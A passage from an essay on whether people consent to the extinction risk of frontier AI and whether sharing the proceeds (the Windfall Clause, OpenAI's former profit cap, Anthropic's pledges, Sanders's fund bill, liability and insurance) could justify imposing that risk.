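People can use a chatbot without accepting the risk of developing frontier AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 percent of American adults use chatbots and 63 percent think AI is advancing too quickly, so at least one in nine must be in both groups. Americans under 30 stand out for using AI, yet they are also the most likely to expect harm from it. This is consistent, because a student who gives up ChatGPT loses useful help with her studies and makes no noticeable difference to whether humanity survives. She has reason to keep using it even if she objects to the risk.

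People can like AI and still feel they had no choice about it. In China, where enthusiasm was highest in Edelman's poll, 85 percent of those who trusted AI agreed that generative AI was "being forced upon me whether I want it or not".

Refusal in a poll isn't conclusive either. Kant thought that a people's present unwillingness doesn't show that it couldn't agree, and a frightened person can turn down a good bet. The polls are better evidence against the separate claim that people have in some sense already agreed.

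### Majority consent or a cost-benefit judgement

Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Some supporters of rapid AI development think this is the wrong standard. They argue that nobody asked humanity to approve agriculture or the Industrial Revolution, and that whole societies can't meaningfully consent to changes that large. They think it would be better to weigh the harms and benefits and go ahead if the benefits are greater.

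Frontier AI differs from agriculture in ways that weaken the historical comparison. Agriculture spread over thousands of years without anyone directing it, and the first farmers had no reason to think that planting wheat might kill everyone. A few identifiable companies are building frontier AI, some of their leaders have published estimates of the danger, and pollsters can reach much of the world in a week. A majority vote also wouldn't let one person's refusal block development, as giving everyone a veto would.

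Supporters of cost-benefit judgement have a better point about polls. If you ask people whether to be careful with a technology that has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity, they'll say yes. But people normally decide whether to use a technology by comparing its risks with its benefits, and they can't do that when a question mentions only the risks.

One way to get better answers could be to have 100 randomly chosen people spend several months studying the question, with time to read and to question experts on every side. Some cost-benefit supporters say they wouldn't defer to such a panel. They argue that a few months is too short to master so complicated a subject, and that people think differently about public policy than about their own lives. We leave vaccine policy to specialists for similar reasons.

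This is a reasonable view about expertise, but it is awkward for anyone who also relies on hypothetical consent. If the considered opinion of informed people wouldn't count, it's unclear what it means to say that people would agree if they were informed and reasoned well. The supporter is then relying on his own judgement of what is good for them.

A specialist can estimate how likely a vaccine is to cause a fever, but to learn how much a woman cares about her grandchildren compared with living to 1,000, he still has to ask her. In the discussion of *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) writes that even in less-than-ideal scenarios people could probably secure something like a comfortable retirement, which would make creating AI agents worthwhile for him personally. That is a sensible preference, but someone who expects no such retirement, or who already has one, may want something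 else.

Majority consent also has a weakness, because voters can be as self-interested as shareholders. Suppose six people in ten would get a life-extending treatment if superintelligence went well, and the other four knew they wouldn't. If everyone voted in their own interest, the launch would win by six to four, and the four would have to run the risk for the benefit of the six. If the numbers were reversed, voters would reject the launch, and a man dying of cancer might lose his only chance of a cure because most of them expected no benefit for themselves.

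## Whether sharing the proceeds would repair the justification

In the imagined vote on superintelligence, four people in ten had no reason to vote yes because they knew they would never receive the life-extending treatment. A binding promise of the treatment would give them the same reason to vote yes as everyone else. If exposing everyone to extinction risk is wrong because the gains are unequal, sharing the gains should solve the problem. Companies, politicians and researchers have proposed several ways to do that.

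The farmer with no internet connection would ask five questions about any such scheme. Is anyone obliged to pay, or is the money a gift? Does the scheme include people outside the company's home country? Does it pay while the danger lasts, or only after AI has succeeded? Who decides where the money goes? Does it cover people who would otherwise gain nothing?

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise, before any of them has a serious prospect of making enormous profits, to give away part of any such profits. The rate rises in steps, like an income tax, with the steps set by the company's profit as a share of annual world output. In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion.

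| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit in this range | Owed on a profit of $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Nothing, since profit is below this range |

The company would give away about $488 billion and keep $4.5 trillion. Divided among ten billion people, the gift comes to $49 each per year. That is trivial for an American, who on Jones's figures should want about $100,000 to accept a 1 percent risk of death. But someone as poor as the farmer should want only about $680 for the same risk, and she would collect that in 14 years. So the net-gain test is cheapest to satisfy for the poorest people, which is uncomfortable, because the only reason is that they have so little money.

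She might die before receiving any money, because the clause requires payment only after a company makes enormous profits. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, and a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of yearly profit, or 0.1% of that output. It could endanger everyone for years without earning that much.

The best feature of the clause is that companies sign before they know who will win. O'Keefe and colleagues calculate that a company with a 1 percent chance of such profits would face an expected cost of about $650 million, some 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They think American law would permit the promise because courts judge a company's donations by their expected cost when it commits to them. But that expected cost is higher now than it was in 2019. If a company's chance of success is 20 percent, the same calculation gives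 $13 billion, and shareholders would probably resist.

O'Keefe and colleagues offered the clause to stimulate debate, and the schemes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since adopted work differently. They worry that a company might use accounting tricks to avoid paying, or simply refuse, and one with $5 trillion of yearly profit would be hard to beat in court. Unlike most taxes, the clause could send money across borders, which they count as an advantage partly because "humanity at large will have borne the risk". They leave open who would distribute the money.

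### OpenAI's profit cap

In 2019 OpenAI set up a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to its nonprofit. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that the October 2025 reorganisation removed this cap so that OpenAI could raise money like other technology firms. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received ordinary shares, and OpenAI says all stockholders now share proportionally in any increase in value.

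Suppose investors had put in $10 billion under the old cap, which would have limited them to $1 trillion. If the company eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap but $130 billion with 26 percent of the shares. If it paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the cap and $2.6 trillion with the shares, though its right to extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold would narrow that gap. Ordinary shares are therefore better for the nonprofit if AI is a good business, but the cap was better if AI transforms the world, which is when a few owners would become extremely rich without a cap.

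Mowshowitz argued that a fair price for the nonprofit's claim would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI defends the restructure by saying it needed the investment. eWeek reports that SoftBank could have cut its planned $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't converted. Losing $10 billion would have been a real setback, but the report also suggests that SoftBank might have invested $20 billion anyway, so at least some of the profit above the cap may be more than investors required.

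The cap lasted only six years, even though it was part of OpenAI's legal structure. Taylor (2025) writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and made several changes as a result. The attorneys general had some power to protect the nonprofit's claim, but nobody in the talks represented the farmer.

Taylor says the Foundation will first commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which includes technical work to reduce AI's risks. Spending on AI resilience is also a way of sharing the proceeds, though it is easy to overlook. A cure has to reach the farmer through a clinic, and money through a bank or a phone. If research makes extinction less likely, she benefits immediately, wherever she lives, and nobody has to identify her first.

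### Anthropic's pledges and its fund

The seven founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. Sataua (2026) bases the estimate in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* on the last private share price. A month later the offering price made the pledge worth $112 billion, as Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. In its filing, the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't decided who will get the money or when, and they may have to wait up to a year before they can sell most of their shares.

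Anthropic has also put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, 2026, into a Public Benefit Fund. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Like the Windfall Clause, this would give the public a larger fraction as the company succeeds, but the board may choose to add nothing. Anthropic wholly owns and controls the fund that received the shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted in October that the company hadn't said who would oversee the fund or receive its support, and Canelakes found no timetable for payments a month later.

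Employees have also pledged shares, and the company matches each one with up to three of its own. Canelakes values the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares at about $144 billion combined. At the same share price, the founders' pledge would be worth about $118 billion, for a total of $262 billion.

That would be one of the largest gifts in history, and it comes to about $32 per person worldwide. If it all went to the poorest 800 million people instead, each would get about $330. On Jones's assumptions, that would compensate them for roughly a half-percent risk of death. So these gifts could satisfy the net-gain test for the very poor if the risk from AI is small, but not if it is anywhere near the 10 to 25 percent that Dario Amodei once estimated. Anthropic is also just one of several companies adding to the danger.

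The gifts do have an advantage over the Windfall Clause. Some employees may be able to donate their shares next spring, and charities can then sell them and spend the money while the people at risk are still alive. The fund might make what Anthropic calls "direct distributions to specific populations", but Anthropic's example is workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and the farmer may not be one of them.

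### Public stakes in AI companies

Governments could make sharing compulsory. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed an American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would make AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales give up half their shares as a one-time tax. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could spend 5 percent of its value each year, and that Sanders expects Americans to get about $1,000 each at first. It also reports that the bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies might challenge the law as unconstitutional if it did pass.

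The $1,000 annual payment looks optimistic. Paying it to some 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion a year. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $680 billion in total, more than four times Microsoft's annual profit at its latest quarterly rate. Sanders acknowledges that many AI firms don't make a profit yet. Even if the fund could pay it, $1,000 a year would compensate an average American for only about a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death.

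Others have suggested smaller stakes. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, describes a Financial Times report that Sam Altman had floated the idea that leading AI companies give 5 percent of their equity to an American public fund. Donald Trump has talked of making the public "a partner", and eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* describes a proposal to put AI shares into "Trump Accounts", savings accounts for American children. As of July, nobody had published details of Trump's discussions with the companies, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

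All of these would pay Americans. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* promises direct payments "to the American people", along with money for their health care, education and housing. If Congress divided the same $340 billion among everyone on Earth, each person would get about $42. American voters would have to give up nearly all their payment to include the farmer, and it's hard to imagine a national legislature approving that.

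A public stake could also make the danger worse. A government that depends on AI profits has a reason to protect them, and the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives. The fund's commissioners would have to promote both public safety and financial solvency, and a long delay for safety testing might improve safety but hurt solvency. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that companies offering stakes may be seeking insurance against regulation. If that's right, a company would be paying the government to tolerate the risk, and people outside the country would bear that risk without receiving anything.

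Unlike the other American proposals, Sanders's bill would give the public fund votes and seats on company boards. Sanders says he wants people to have "the ability to stand up and say no". The votes and seats would give some of the people exposed to the risk a part in the decision, although they would exercise it through seven presidential appointees.

### Sharing between countries

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish three things that could be shared with the rest of the world: the means of building AI, such as computing power, access to finished systems, and the proceeds. One proposal for sharing the proceeds is an "AI Growth Bond", which would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally.

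Cheap access to a chatbot does nothing for a farmer without a device. Computing power might help her more, if scientists in her country used it to breed better maize. But Clare and colleagues point out that spreading powerful systems and the means to build them could intensify competition or help people misuse AI, so a more equal division of the gains could increase everybody's risk. Money is safer, though a payment to the farmer's government may never reach her village. Clare and colleagues also note that sharing schemes may be unnecessary if AI's benefits spread through the market, as Nordhaus's history of innovation suggests they might.

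Some proposals combine sharing the benefits of AI with safety agreements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that states without advanced AI could receive AI resources and technology in return for joining a safety treaty. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that a single international body develop advanced AI and distribute the benefits fairly among its member states.

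Such a treaty would address the risk as well as the gains, and governments would actually have to agree to it. This is close to what Kant recommended for states that endanger one another. But a government that refused to sign would get no benefits and still share the danger. Its choice is less like an ordinary bargain than an offer to someone already in the path of the bullet. Some governments also don't represent their people, so a dictator's signature would be little evidence of what the farmer accepts.

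| Scheme | Does it bind? | Does it reach other countries? | When does it pay? | Who decides? | Does it cover people who would otherwise gain nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Yes, for companies that sign | It could | After huge profits | Distributors not yet chosen | Possibly |
| OpenAI's former cap | Yes, until OpenAI replaced it | It could | After huge profits | The nonprofit's board | Possibly |
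| OpenAI Foundation's shares | The charity owns them but chooses how to spend | It could | Already, in small amounts | The Foundation's board | Yes, if cures reach them or the risk falls |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | No | They could | Perhaps from 2027 | The founders | Undecided |
| Anthropic's fund | The first 5% is in place, the rest is optional | It could | No timetable | Anthropic | Undecided |
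| Sanders's bill | Yes, if it passes | No | When companies pay dividends | A board the president appoints | Only Americans |
| Treaty with benefit-sharing | Yes, for members | Yes, for members | Depends on the treaty | Member governments | Only if their government joins and passes it on |

None of these schemes gives the farmer an enforceable right to be paid while the danger lasts. The gifts might reach her, but nobody has to send them, and the compulsory American scheme excludes her.

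### Making the risk-taker pay

Liability, by contrast, takes money from companies that cause harm, which gives them a reason to be careful. It would help the farmer mainly by making AI safer.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) tries to solve the problem that no court can award damages after extinction. Victims in an ordinary lawsuit usually have to prove that the company was careless, but American courts don't treat the decision to build an AI system as careless in itself, as Weil explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. Weil would therefore apply strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care, as people who blast with dynamite do. The size of the worst disasters is also an obstacle. In Weil's example, given in Noema, a system kills a million people.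 The damages would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to care whether the system might kill two million.

Weil's answer is to collect for the catastrophe in advance, through smaller accidents. Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of escaping its developers' control and doing $100 million of damage, and a one-in-a-million chance of escaping in a similar way and killing everyone. If each of eight billion lives counts for $1 million, extinction would be an $8,000 trillion loss, and a one-in-a-million chance of it is an expected loss of $8 billion. Nobody could sue for that loss afterwards. So if the smaller accident happens, the court adds $80 billion in punitive damages to the $100 million. Before the accident, a 10 percent chance of paying $80 billion gives the company a reason to take the $8 billion seriously. (The figures are invented, but the method is Weil's.)

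The example also shows that the method falls short when the risk is much larger. If the chance of extinction is 2 percent instead of one in a million, the expected loss is $160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. However courts divided that sum among smaller accidents, no company could pay it. Insurance wouldn't help much, since *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimates that insurers could feasibly cover about $20 billion. The threat of bankruptcy after a near miss would still make companies more careful, but it couldn't make them bear anything near the full expected loss.

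Weil also acknowledges that the method works badly if small accidents are rare, because a company can then reasonably hope to avoid being sued before it either succeeds or causes a catastrophe. Companies might also learn to prevent small accidents without making extinction less likely. Weil would therefore allow the extra damages only where the precautions that prevent the small accident would also help prevent the large one. The law would have to change, because American courts normally award punitive damages for malice or recklessness and have never based them on harms that might have happened but didn't.

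For companies that don't expect any small accidents, Weil recommends compulsory insurance. A developer would have to find an insurer before training or releasing a powerful system, and it would need more cover as the system's dangerous abilities grew. The insurer would lose money if the system proved dangerous but wouldn't get rich if it worked, so it would have the least reason of anyone involved to be too optimistic.

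*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses nuclear power as a model and proposes that AI developers alone be liable for certain catastrophes, without proof of fault but only up to a limit. The limit makes the risk insurable and keeps premiums affordable. It also leaves the public to bear any losses above it, whereas OpenAI's old profit cap gave the public the gains above a certain size. The paper defends the limit on the grounds that a bankrupt company can't pay more than it has anyway. That is true, but it's an odd reason to let the company keep all of its profits.

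*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) criticises Weil's extra damages as a confusing signal and doubts that courts could find small accidents closely enough related to extinction. It proposes that the government insure the worst disasters and charge each developer a premium that depends on the risk. The government couldn't pay anybody after extinction, so for that risk the premium would in effect be a tax on endangering people. Unlike damages, the tax would be due whether or not anything went wrong, and a government could use it to compensate people for being exposed to the risk. The premium would be hard to set because nobody knows the probability.

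### What perfect sharing could achieve

Suppose all the practical problems were solved and a binding agreement gave every person on Earth an equal share of whatever frontier AI produces, including any cures. Much of that share would still be a promise, because nobody can distribute a cure for ageing before it exists.

Equal sharing would satisfy the net-gain test for many people, but only if the risk were small enough, below about 9 percent in the example with 100 people. For people who care above all about humanity's survival, the risk may outweigh any share of the proceeds, in which case they wouldn't agree to it even under a fair division.

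Sharing the proceeds equally would help most with the fair-terms test, since nobody could complain about getting less than others. But the terms include the danger as well as the money. At a 2 percent risk, an equal split of 10 units each gives everyone an expected gain of 7.8 units. If a slower version halved the risk but reduced each share by half a unit, the expected gain would rise to about 8.4 units. All 100 people could then reasonably object to the fast version, even though it divides the gains equally.

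Sharing the proceeds satisfies the shared-end test only if it is part of what the company is trying to do. If a company mainly wants to beat its competitors and gives money away afterwards, the farmer can be glad of the money without sharing the company's purpose. A binding limit on profit is better evidence that a company means to benefit everybody than a pledge it can withdraw, which is one reason to regret the end of OpenAI's profit cap.

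Sharing the proceeds would not help meet the possibility test, because the farmer would know no more about the risk than before and have no more power to refuse it. Whether perfect sharing answers the Kantian objection therefore depends on how much the test matters once the terms are good.

### Does a fair share give anyone authority?

A defender can say that the farmer's lack of consent matters very little. If the head of the laboratory runs the same risk as she does and gets the same share, he is making a decision that somebody has to make and that affects them both equally, rather than endangering her for his own profit. Stopping would also impose an outcome on people without their consent. A man dying of cancer didn't agree to lose his last chance of a cure because other people were cautious. Whatever happens, some people will get an outcome they would have refused, so the best anyone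 can do is choose terms that are good for each person and fair to all of them.

There is a lot of truth in the view that sharing the proceeds would repair the justification. Suppose a town votes, with some residents opposed, to build a dam above its own houses. The dam will give everybody cheap electricity, but if it bursts they will all drown. If the risk is very small and the benefits are fairly shared, most people would say the town may build it.

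But suppose that a private company builds the same dam without asking the town, and sends every household an equal share of the profits. The risk and the benefits haven't changed. Yet the residents would surely be angry, and they would be right to ask who gave the company permission. The company doesn't get permission by sending them a cheque, however large. Part of their anger, but not all of it, would be about losing the practical advantages of a vote, such as a public inquiry into whether the dam is safe. If an inquiry later found that the company had built the dam very well, the residents could still say that the decision had been theirs to make.

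The law lets others take some rights without the holder's consent if they pay. A government may take a person's land to build a railway if it pays her a fair price, but her neighbour may not take it for his garden, even at twice the price. Nobody may take one of her kidneys without her consent, whatever they pay and however many people it would help. A transaction is hardly a sale if the buyer alone decides that it will happen and sets the price.

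Much of the disagreement is about whether a risk of death is more like the land or the kidney. Ordinary risks are more like the land, or even less protected, because drivers endanger pedestrians every day without permission and pay only if they hit someone. It would be absurd to treat a one-in-a-billion chance of death like the loss of a kidney. A 10 percent chance seems much closer to the kidney, and nearly everyone would refuse to let a stranger impose it on them in return for a fair payment. So a defender who thinks the risk from AI is tiny can reasonably say that fair sharing is enough, but someone who thinks it is large can't. Their disagreement may be about the size of the risk, which no one knows, rather than about morality.

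Some payments also can't count as compensation for danger, because companies may already owe them for other reasons. *Democratising AI* (2023) argues for sharing profits partly because generative AI gets its value from centuries of human work. If a company owes the farmer's country something for songs and stories in its training data, it can't pay that debt and then claim the same money bought the right to risk her life.

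Payments could also make refusal harder. If millions of people come to depend on a yearly AI dividend, a vote to stop a dangerous project is also a vote to cut their income. That may be a legitimate reason for them to want the project to continue, but the laboratories could not easily defend the risk by citing consent that people gave after they could no longer afford to refuse.

A vote isn't enough either. A majority can be as selfish as any shareholder, so a legitimate decision also needs decent terms. Still, the power to refuse is worth more to the farmer than a promised share, because she could use it to demand a share, a safer project, or both. A share alone wouldn't let her stop the project, and she might lose the share if the company changed its mind, as OpenAI did about its profit cap.
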